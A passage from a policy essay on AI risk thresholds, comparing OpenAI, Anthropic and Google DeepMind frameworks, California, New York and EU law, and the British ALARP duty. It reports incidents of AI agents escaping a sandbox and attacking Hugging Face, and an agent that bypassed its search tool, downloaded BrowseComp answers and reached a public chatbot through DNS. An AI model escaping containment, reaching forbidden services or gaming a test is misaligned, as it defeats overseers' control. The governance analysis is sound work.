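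A stronger reply is that a published threshold lets outsiders catch a company breaking it, even if the company chose the threshold itself. Because xAI had published a limit of one half, readers who saw the 71.9% for Grok Code Fast 1 could tell that the company had made an exception to its own rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes the related point that an explicit limit exposes any later weakening of standards, which is how xAI's critics could notice that its limit had disappeared.

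Exposure did not stop the release, and it gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer can be publicly shown to have missed a promised rate below one half, but almost never to have broken a promise to avoid "meaningful" risk. Legal penalties for breaking one's own policy, which California has introduced, could strengthen this incentive as long as companies choose how precise to make their promises. There is no evidence that this is why xAI removed its figures. A regulator could correct the incentive by requiring a measurable limit, even before it was ready to say what the limit should be.

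The remaining reply is that, for at least the next few releases, the alternative to a company's own threshold may be no threshold at all. Koessler and colleagues accepted in 2024 that regulators are the most legitimate body to set limits on risk, but urged companies to start setting them. Khlaaf and West concede that agreeing on acceptable levels of risk can take "years or decades", whereas OpenAI settled the question for Astra in less than a month.

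The experts rated letting companies set thresholds now and governments later at −1.03. That approach would have left companies to act alone at first and governments to act alone afterwards, which the experts also disliked. Koessler and colleagues' proposal requires neither, so the rating need not count against it. A company can begin by publishing a draft threshold, asking outsiders to criticise it and explaining why it accepted or rejected their suggestions.

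Temporary self-certification could become permanent because it suits the companies. Dividing the work from the start would make that less likely. The developer could run the tests, an accredited auditor could repeat some of them and publish the results without permission, and a public body could have the power to reject the threshold. None of the twelve policies SaferAI graded gave auditors even the freedom to publish.

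## How thresholds have worked in company practice and in law

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have usually added safeguards to models that neared or reached one of their thresholds and then released them, sometimes late or to a limited group. OpenAI also paused the training of its most advanced models twice in 2026, but both times its agents had already got onto the internet without permission.

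### OpenAI at its High and Critical levels

OpenAI's models approached its High threshold for biology in June 2025. A year later, OpenAI said it had responded with stronger safeguards, more testing and help from outside experts. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High to be cautious. In December it warned that people might be able to misuse "any frontier model in the industry" for cyberattacks, and two months later it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In both cases, OpenAI added safeguards and released the model.

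The Critical level, which GPT-6 Astra reached in August 2026, burdened OpenAI more. From 7 August, the company required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not only during training and tests. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. On 18 August, a significant number of its training and testing jobs were still on hold, waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning did not restart until 28 August. OpenAI also encrypted saved copies of the model and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it.

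A company that regarded its threshold as a formality would probably not have gone to this much trouble. How long the threshold delayed Astra is less clear. OpenAI wrote that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release", but it had not announced a planned release date to compare with the actual one. In the same weeks, it was also repairing its security after the attack on Hugging Face, so some of the delay would have happened anyway.

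When OpenAI released Astra, it did not invoke the clause that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In its announcements about Astra, OpenAI mentions no rival's model and defends the release by citing the strength of Astra's own safeguards.

### An attack from below the threshold

OpenAI had been watching for a model that could attack well-defended systems, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models it had not placed at the Critical level. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), thousands of agents escaped their sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, and hundreds of them took part in the attack. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had never designated an earlier model as Critical.

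This matters because the OpenAI framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level and above. At the time of the attack, OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on its internal coding agents and most advanced training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The company later tested the safeguards it had already been using for customers at the time of the attack and concluded that they would have prevented it, but they were not in place where the attack began.

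That is roughly what the permission objection predicts: a company does less below the point where a rule starts to require protection. OpenAI's documents do not show that it left the safeguards off because the framework allowed it to. Cost could also explain the gap, or OpenAI may simply have overlooked the safeguards. But an employee who wanted stricter monitoring of a model below Critical could not have cited the framework's rule on development. OpenAI more or less accepted this criticism in August, when it wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

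### What set off the pauses

OpenAI gave two reasons for its first pause, the attack on Hugging Face and the evidence that Astra might be Critical, but the dates suggest that the attack prompted it. Kahn reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and paused training in late July for two weeks. The company concluded that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level only on the night of 6 August, after evaluations over the previous few days. By 1 September it was describing the pause only as having come after the attack.

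The threshold led OpenAI to halt part of its internal use of Astra on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. This is the clearest case in OpenAI's record of a threshold working as its supporters hope, because the company held back before anyone had used the model to cause harm. The attack had led to a broader halt, while this one covered only part of the work on one model.

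The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, seventeen days after Astra's release. OpenAI was training an agent to find information about a person from clues in a blog post. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent's search tool returned irrelevant results, so it tried and failed to query other search engines directly. It guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and downloaded the test's questions from the stored copy to look for the answer. It also found that it could reach a public chatbot through the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones.

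The training process had correctly penalised this behaviour, but OpenAI still abandoned that model's training. It then stopped all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested its defences again by attacking them. No capability threshold was involved. OpenAI said it did this because its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) had relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. One agent had shown that the first assumption was false.

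Thresholds are meant to work before harm occurs, but in both of these pauses the warning came from an escape. This is partly because a capability threshold depends on what a model can do in a test, while the escapes also depended on how well OpenAI had secured the test. A model far below the Critical threshold can get out of a badly sealed sandbox. A lower Critical threshold would have brought in safeguards sooner, but it would not have revealed a flaw in the network filter.

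OpenAI has since added rules that depend on a model's behaviour or on the company's own preparations. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes procedures under which a monitoring alert goes to staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, who must pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This threshold is also fixed in advance, but a model can cross it at any level of capability.

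On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admitted that a full safety case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power was for now "an aspirational north star". The pause ended on 1 October. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. It had also cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

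These rules cover some of what fell below the old thresholds, although OpenAI still writes the case and decides whether it is good enough. If the company had required such a review in July, someone would at least have had to write down why the agents could not get out, and a second person might have checked.

### Anthropic's changing promises

Anthropic once made the clearest promise to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This wording comes close to granting the permission that defenders say thresholds do not grant, because it describes the remaining risk as acceptable.

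Anthropic relaxed one requirement of its third safety level eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with that level's protections. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, no longer required the level's security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. But Anthropic applied the remaining protections before it had established that Opus 4 needed them. A company looking only for the easiest way past its threshold would have waited for a firm result.

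In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the company's promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready with an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Under these commitments, Anthropic would delay development in some circumstances if it had a significant lead. Whether it delays now depends on its lead as well as its safeguards, and Anthropic has to judge the size of that lead itself.

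*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it could not later back out. This is a fair account of the text but a weaker defence of the policy, because competition is the main reason a company would want to break a promise to pause, and an exception for competition lets it do so.

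Anthropic revised the policy four more times between February and 8 July. The revisions included changes to the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. These updates did not necessarily weaken the thresholds. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of each revision, so outsiders can at least see what has changed.

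These risk reports now serve much of the purpose that the promise to pause once did. The August report's section on misalignment rests on eight claims, one of which is that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour without Anthropic's knowledge is "very unlikely". The critics of 2023 would recognise the problem with such imprecise wording. The report gives readers far more reasoning than a pass-or-fail threshold would, and includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. But it contains fewer commitments that readers could show had been broken. The policy also provides for external reviewers.

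### Restraint without a threshold

Anthropic's handling of cyberattack risk helps test whether companies hold back models only when a threshold requires it, because Anthropic had no threshold for that risk. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy said that a model able to automate sophisticated attacks might pose serious risks, but it deferred setting a threshold, and version 3.0 dropped the category. If companies hold back only when required, one would expect Anthropic to have released its best hacking models without restriction.

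In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic stated that its scaling policy had not required this. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI reserved that model's most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers five months later. OpenAI had crossed its highest cyber threshold, while Anthropic had restricted its model without having a cyber threshold at all.

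Two cases cannot show that thresholds make no difference. Anthropic had spent years writing policies about dangerous capabilities, and its staff might have reacted less quickly without that practice. Anthropic could also have decided the other way without breaking any rule, whereas OpenAI would have had to explain itself. The comparison does count against the idea that a company without a threshold for some danger will treat it as permitted. Fear of the consequences or of the publicity can also restrain a company.

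By August 2026 both companies were releasing some models first to selected partners and slowing the release of others. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) summed up the position as "neither is stopping". Anthropic went further in November. It activated part of its scaling policy, according to a *Financial Times* report that Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed just before the company's stock market flotation. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the stated purpose was to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

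That purpose is broader than any single threshold, and it is unclear how much the activated part of the policy contributed to the pause. Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposed principles for legislation. He argued that the danger from a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to withhold it at signs of trouble. Anthropic had removed its unconditional requirement nine months earlier, so the pause was largely voluntary.

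### One danger, three different thresholds

Google DeepMind disclosed an early warning for Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyber capabilities in spring 2025. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early warning level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It released the model with extra safeguards and continued testing. This is difficult to compare with what OpenAI did at its High level because the companies' thresholds measure different things.

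*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three companies' wording on cyberattacks. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, such as automating an attack from start to finish. Google DeepMind's applies when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, for example if it could automate attacks but few criminals had access to it. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other two companies.

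The paper finds that companies have produced their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification", and often apply them with private tests that outsiders cannot repeat. This makes it hard to prove or refute the objection that thresholds license risky development. If two companies say that their models are below their thresholds, nobody outside can tell which has accepted more risk. A company with a vague threshold also puts pressure on the others, which gain nothing by stopping earlier. The companies know this, and Google DeepMind writes that its framework will protect society effectively only if "all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

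As a remedy, Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all companies, expressed as expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, it adds $25 million, bringing the expected harm to $45 million a year.

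They then adjust the added harm for how the company releases the model. The multiplier is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers, lower if only vetted users can, and possibly higher if people can download the model and strip out its safeguards. With a multiplier of 0.2 for vetted users, the model in the example would add $5 million a year. A capability threshold doesn't account for who has access. Astra remained above OpenAI's Critical threshold no matter how few people could use its most advanced features, but limiting access would have lowered its expected harm.

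The calculation also shows why a model just below a capability threshold may be much less safe than one far below it. An attack usually has several stages that must all succeed, so their probabilities multiply. One test that Anterola and colleagues draw on has 32 steps. A model that managed each step 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete all 32 about 19% of the time (0.95^32). At 98% a step, it would complete them about 52% of the time. A small improvement that looks minor in a test of single steps can therefore more than double the chance that an attack succeeds.

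Nobody can yet fill in the formula with confidence. Anterola and colleagues call their inputs illustrative. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. A model that increased cybercrime by 1% would add $5 billion a year in losses on the central estimate, with a range from $1 billion to $10 billion. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any figure.

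They had more success with AI that automates AI research. There, they set the harm aside and measured whether a model breaks the previous trend in the rate of progress. They think one such threshold could already cover all three companies' wording. A common threshold would make it easier to notice when one company was running more risk than another, but it would still need a body with the power to audit and penalise the companies.

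### What the law requires

Some critics predicted in 2023 that governments would turn the companies' voluntary policies into law, and they were largely right. GovAI describes these policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. In July 2025 the EU published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements. All three regimes leave developers to choose their own thresholds.

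| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The developer, which must justify it to the EU's AI Office | The developer | The developer |
| Who checks it | The developer, usually independent evaluators, and the AI Office | The developer, though the attorney general can sue | The developer, with a new state office and the attorney general overseeing it |
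| What the developer owes below it | Continued monitoring, security and incident reports | Whatever its own framework promises, and incident reports | Whatever its own framework promises, and incident reports |
| Whether compliance protects it | Partly, as evidence of compliance with the AI Act | No general immunity | No general immunity |

The EU has gone furthest in controlling what happens at the threshold. A developer that signs its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must define measurable levels of risk, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

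The final Code drops the second draft's separate condition for stopping over risks already below the unacceptable level, leaving a single test of whether the risk is acceptable. This makes it more open to the permission objection than the Seoul commitments, because any risk that passes the test is acceptable by definition. The AI Act still requires developers of the most powerful models to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, with no exemption for risks below a company's chosen level. Signing the Code helps a company show that it has met this duty, but the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence, so the AI Office could still object.

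SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly makes companies keep their own promises. A large developer must publish a framework that explains its thresholds and safeguards, and must then follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. When xAI released a model in August 2025 that exceeded its own limit on dishonesty, it faced only criticism. Had SB 53 been in force, xAI might have been fined. But the law lets a developer rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

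California's SB 53 defines the harm that a framework must address. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, severe harm starts at thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage could therefore count as catastrophic under SB 53 but fall well short of severe under OpenAI's framework.

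OpenAI has dealt with the mismatch by keeping two documents. It announced the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to explain how its practices fit the requirements of California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The framework acknowledges that the older policy "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". The law has therefore extended the company's public commitments to smaller disasters without changing the threshold for severe harm in the older policy.

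Under SB 53, staying below a threshold gives a developer no immunity from injury lawsuits. The law bars California's cities and counties from adding their own requirements on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but the state legislature can still pass stricter ones. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. That duty does not depend on the company's thresholds, which is sensible because escapes, rather than test results, prompted both of OpenAI's training pauses.

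A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have imposed a stronger duty, forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could have broken that rule while staying below every threshold in its own policy, for instance by leaving out a cheap safeguard. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill closer to California's law. The amended act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

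## Proposals for a duty to keep reducing risk below the threshold

New York's deleted ban on unreasonable risk would have applied to developers even when they stayed below all their own thresholds. The EU's AI Act still requires them to mitigate systemic risks at any level, but it doesn't specify when they have done enough. Since 1949, British safety law has set that point by requiring employers to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which roughly means adding safeguards until the burden of the next one would far outweigh its benefit.

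If AI law required developers to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a developer just below an intolerable-risk threshold would still have to make any reasonably practicable reductions, and a regulator could penalise it for failing to make them. Defenders of thresholds say that other duties continue below the threshold, and ALARP would be one of them.

### Three regions instead of one line

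In 1992, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published a document on how much risk from nuclear power stations people should tolerate. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains that the document divided risk into three regions. Risk in the top region is unacceptable, risk in the bottom region is broadly acceptable, and risk in between is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE developed the scheme further in 2001. It is now reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but said in June 2025 that it had no intention of changing the principles behind the three regions.

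As Koessler and colleagues explain, the nuclear limits mentioned earlier (1 in 10,000 a year and 1 in a million) apply to the risk of death for one member of the public. Regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, and these vary widely. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the chance becomes unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, and at 1 in a billion under a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations.

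In this scheme "tolerable" is weaker than "acceptable". Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence (2013) says that people who tolerate a risk live with it for the sake of some benefit, keep it under review and reduce it further when they can. An acceptable risk is one that society is prepared to take "as it is". A company whose risk is just below the unacceptable region is therefore in the tolerable region, where it has a duty to reduce the risk further.

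### When a safeguard costs too much

The test for the middle region comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. The court required mine owners to weigh the risk against the "money, time or trouble" needed to avert it. An owner could refuse a safeguard only by showing that this burden was in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* contrasts ALARP with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a company rejects a safeguard if it costs more than it is worth. Under ALARP, the company must adopt the safeguard unless the cost is grossly disproportionate, and the company must prove that it is. As extreme examples, HSE says £1 million is obviously too much to spend to spare five workers bruised knees, but obviously not too much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

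Between these extremes, inspectors sometimes use a disproportion factor. A company can refuse a safeguard if its cost divided by its benefit is greater than this factor, according to UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views. HSE has no fixed way of choosing the factor. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE submitted to the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. According to training slides from the UK Ministry of Defence (2019), HSE will not consider a company's small size or lack of money as a reason for a lower factor.

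The duty is more modest than "keep reducing risk" suggests. HSE tells its inspectors not to demand every conceivable safeguard or assume that a precaution is reasonably practicable because a few careful companies have adopted it. A company may drop a precaution that goes beyond what the law requires. It should review from time to time whether better safeguards have become available, and adopt them unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. The requirement can also tighten or relax if new evidence shows that a hazard is worse or milder than people thought. These reviews would have to be frequent for AI, because both the dangers and the safeguards change within months.

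### One safeguard, with and without the duty

Suppose a model could help someone carry out an attack that would kill 10,000 people. The developer estimates the chance of this at 1 in 20,000 a year, and the law forbids any chance above 1 in 10,000. This limit is invented, and it is lenient, since the British transport rule applies the same figure to accidents that kill a tenth as many people. The estimated risk is half the limit, so if the threshold is the only rule, the developer has no duty to reduce the risk further.

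Suppose a safeguard would remove 80% of the risk, lowering the yearly chance of an attack by 4 in 100,000. If the attack would kill 10,000 people, that means 0.4 fewer expected deaths a year. If the regulator values preventing one death at £2 million, the safeguard is worth £800,000 a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must adopt it if it costs up to £8 million a year, whereas the threshold alone would not require it however little it cost.

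Once the safeguard is in place, the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 a year. Another safeguard that halved this would prevent 0.05 expected deaths a year, and the developer would have to pay up to £1 million a year for it. The amount a developer must spend on a further safeguard therefore falls as the risk does, so the duty does not require unlimited spending.

The result depends heavily on the developer's original estimate of the chance of an attack. If that estimate had been a hundred times lower, at 5 in 10 million, the most the developer would have to spend on the first safeguard would fall from £8 million to £80,000 a year. Using HSE's factor of 2 for low risks would reduce that to £16,000. An estimate of an event that has never happened could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

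Even so, the duty would settle some cases that a threshold leaves open. The developer in an earlier example stayed under a 1% limit but could have cut its risk of catastrophe from 0.9% to 0.3% for a million dollars. If the catastrophe would kill 1,000 people, the safeguard would prevent six expected deaths. Under ALARP the developer would have to buy it, even if its estimate of the risk were several times too high.

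### What radiation protection adds

Radiation protection also combines a limit with a duty to reduce exposure below it. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, advises a limit of 1 millisievert (a unit of radiation dose) a year for members of the public and an average of 20 a year for workers. Regulators generally assume that even a small dose slightly raises the risk of cancer, so employers must also optimise exposure, which means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. If a hospital technician receives 5 millisieverts a year and a cheap screen would cut that to 2, the hospital cannot refuse to install it on the grounds that the limit is 20.

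Whoever introduces a source of radiation must also justify it by showing that it does more good than harm. Shoe shops once had X-ray machines that let customers see how new shoes fitted. A conscientious shop could have optimised its machine to keep the dose very low, but that would not have justified using it, because a shop assistant could check the fit by hand with no dose at all.

ALARP has no equivalent of justification. It covers how safely a factory must operate, but mostly not whether the factory should exist. A duty to justify would come closer to what Beck wanted, since it leaves open whether to accept a risk at all. Before discussing safeguards, an AI developer would have to explain what good its next model would do that existing models could not, and why this benefit outweighed the added danger.

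It would be hard to judge whether a general-purpose model is justified. The developer could list every disease that the model might help to cure, and nobody could prove the list wrong in advance. In Britain, a government minister, rather than the company that wants to build it, decides whether a new type of nuclear reactor is justified. A duty to justify frontier models would need a similar outside decision, or companies would meet it by adding a page about benefits to each release.

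### How much support the idea has

Schuett and colleagues surveyed AI experts in 2024 and found support for most parts of the three-region scheme. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants' average agreement was 0.90 that companies should add safeguards when risk is between unacceptable and broadly acceptable, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. They also supported a line above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which companies don't need to do anything more (0.91), but they rejected a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks (−0.67).

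The last figure is weaker evidence for ALARP than it looks, because participants also wanted different thresholds for different kinds of harm (1.22). Some may have rejected a single threshold because they wanted separate ones for deaths and economic damage, not because they wanted a duty below it. Participants were neutral (0.02) about having two tiers of thresholds, one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risk, as in the British scheme, and slightly more favorable to having more than two (0.50). The 0.90 is the most direct evidence of support for the duty. That support was fairly broad, but participants didn't agree much on how many tiers should go with it.

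### Risk budgets and control indicators

AI researchers who borrow from older industries don't always include this duty. SaferAI, which graded twelve companies' policies, had earlier proposed its own system in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). It starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed, such as a 1% chance per year of causing $500 million in economic damage. Regulators would ideally set this level through a democratic process, and developers would publish their own until then.

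The developer then turns the tolerance into pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator, usually a test score, measures how dangerous the model is. A key control indicator, such as the number of successful jailbreaks a month, measures how well the safeguards work. In one hypothetical example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the developer must provide a particular level of protection against theft or pause development. Experts choose the figures by breaking an attack into steps and estimating how much a model with a given score would help with each.

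This is more precise than most company policies, but it includes no duty to reduce risk further once the risk is within the tolerance. Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget that developers "are permitted to 'spend'". The developer in the worked example has used half its budget and could use the other half to build a more capable model, whereas ALARP would require it to buy the safeguard. The permission objection is usually unfair to the Seoul commitments, but it describes this budget quite accurately. If a regulator set the budget, the permission would be more legitimate, but developers would still be allowed to use all of it.

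The two approaches could still work well together. The worked example assumed that the safeguard removed 80% of the risk, and a control indicator could provide some evidence for such a figure. If a new filter cut successful jailbreaks from 100 a month to 20, a regulator could estimate how much risk the filter removed. The estimate would be rough, because the remaining 20 might come from the most skilled attackers.

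An April 2026 paper by Ziosi and colleagues, which lists unsolved problems without offering solutions, includes ALARP among the established ways to decide which risks to accept. They note that makers in safety-critical industries often have to show that they cannot reasonably reduce a product's risk any further before releasing it. But they also make a criticism that is serious for the calculation in the worked example. They call cost-benefit analysis "poorly suited" to dangerous and highly uncertain technologies because it handles public goods and unquantifiable harms badly.

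### Estimates that barely exist

That calculation requires estimates of how likely the attack is and how much the safeguard would help, and for frontier AI both are close to guesses. Koessler and colleagues attribute this to the short record of incidents, the poor understanding of why models fail, and the division of knowledge between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have intelligence on attackers. Most of the experts surveyed shared the concern about unreliable estimates (1.23).

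In the great majority of cases, however, HSE's inspectors do not need the calculation. They compare a company's precautions with good practice, meaning the standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law after discussion with employers, unions and others. According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, the three regions apply even to risks that nobody can quantify. Numbers also matter less in British nuclear regulation than in American regulation. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that US operators must show that the chance of reactor core damage is below 1 in 10,000 a year, whereas the British regulator judges case by case whether an operator has done enough.

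In July 2026, an inspector using this kind of judgement could have asked OpenAI why the safeguards it used for customers were missing where the attack on Hugging Face began, without precisely estimating the chance of an attack. If OpenAI had answered that monitoring took too much computing power, it would have had to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Its decision a few weeks later to pay for much wider monitoring suggests that it would have struggled to show this.

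Judgement of this kind won't settle every case, because good practice takes time to form and there are few practices that AI companies, regulators and critics all accept as sufficient. HSE says that a new technology with potentially serious consequences may need a more detailed comparison of costs and benefits, but such comparisons are least reliable for these technologies.

A regulator can make some progress by working backwards from a safeguard's cost to the chance of an attack that would justify it. Suppose the safeguard in the worked example costs £1 million a year. With the same figures for deaths and disproportion, the developer must adopt it if the chance of an attack is above about 1 in 160,000 a year. The regulator and developer then only need to agree on whether the chance is above or below that figure. Since the developer has to prove gross disproportion, it can't avoid the duty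 by saying that nobody knows the chance. If its experts' estimates fall on both sides of that figure, it has not proved its case and should install the safeguard.

ALARP also gives developers a stronger incentive to underestimate risk. A company well below a bare threshold gains nothing by lowering its estimate further, but under ALARP, halving the estimate halves the amount it may have to spend, however far below the threshold it is. Koessler and colleagues suggest precautions against low estimates in general, such as having regulators check them and bringing in outside assessors. A company could also ask different people about different stages of a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent and releasing it, so that nobody has to estimate the whole risk. This would make it harder to aim for a convenient total, but somebody would still have to choose the stages and combine the answers.

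### Who decides what is practicable

A British nuclear operator can't decide alone that it has reduced risk enough. As Behrens and Özcan describe, the operator must submit a safety case explaining why any further reduction would cost too much, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation reviews it. The operator also needs a licence to build or run the plant.

Without such a regulator, ALARP would be one more thing that developers certify about themselves. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which calls for AI developers to learn from established safety engineering, describes a "risk owner" who decides whether to accept the risk left after safeguards or spend more on reducing it. In one of its examples, a developer trains a model on people's feedback so that it refuses to help with weapons. The training may also make the model more inclined to flatter its users, and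 the risk owner may accept that. But the users have no say in the decision.

The word "practicable" gives companies wide discretion, particularly over safeguards that cause delay, because the court in *Edwards* counted time as part of the sacrifice. Suppose a safeguard would delay a release by a month, and the developer says that losing a month to its rivals would cost it £500 million. That looks grossly disproportionate to a benefit of £800,000 a year. The developer could reject almost any safeguard that slowed it down, and the duty would require less as competition intensified.

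A regulator could close this gap by not counting business lost to competitors as a cost of reducing risk. This would be reasonable because if every developer had to accept the same delay, none would fall behind the others. The argument is weaker when some developers are in countries without the rule. But HSE already disregards a company's finances when deciding which safety measures to require, and disregarding its competitive position would be similar.

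Some critics also think ALARP demands too much. Koessler and colleagues mention complaints that it is vague, makes people harmfully cautious and holds back innovation. HSE partly answers these complaints by warning its inspectors not to demand every possible safeguard. The vagueness is harder to remove, because a developer may not know whether it has complied until an inspector disagrees, whereas it can at least read a numerical threshold in advance. That is a reason to keep the upper threshold and add the duty beneath it, so that the clearest cases don't depend on anyone's judgement of cost.

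Some harms shouldn't be weighed against the cost of preventing them. A company that found its model discriminating against Black applicants might argue that the cost of fixing the bias would be grossly disproportionate to the harm. Ziosi and colleagues observe that harms to rights may not be measurable on the same scale as economic harms. A duty designed to prevent deaths therefore shouldn't replace the standards in anti-discrimination law.

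### When the harm could be everyone's death

The calculation gives very different results when the possible harm is human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, a safeguard that lowered the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in a billion would prevent eight expected deaths a year. On the worked example's figures, a developer would have to pay up to £160 million a year for it, or up to £160 billion if it lowered the chance by 1 in a million. Nobody can tell these two safeguards apart with present methods, so the calculation could justify almost any demand on a developer.

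Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They present ALARP as a partial solution, because a risk owner may judge the cost of further reductions grossly disproportionate and go ahead. This doesn't work if the risk owner decides by weighing costs against expected benefits. When the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of making it even slightly less likely, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to that. ALARP would then require every safeguard that helped at all, including abandoning the model.

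The better reply is to address extinction through the upper threshold, by having the regulator set a probability of extinction that is unacceptable however expensive it is to avoid. Developers could not argue about costs above that threshold. Below it, the regulator would judge safeguards by good practice and by how much they plausibly help, without multiplying tiny probabilities by eight billion lives. This is somewhat inconsistent, because the regulator would calculate costs and benefits for smaller disasters but not for the largest one. It is still more workable than a rule whose answer changes a thousandfold with a guess that nobody can check.

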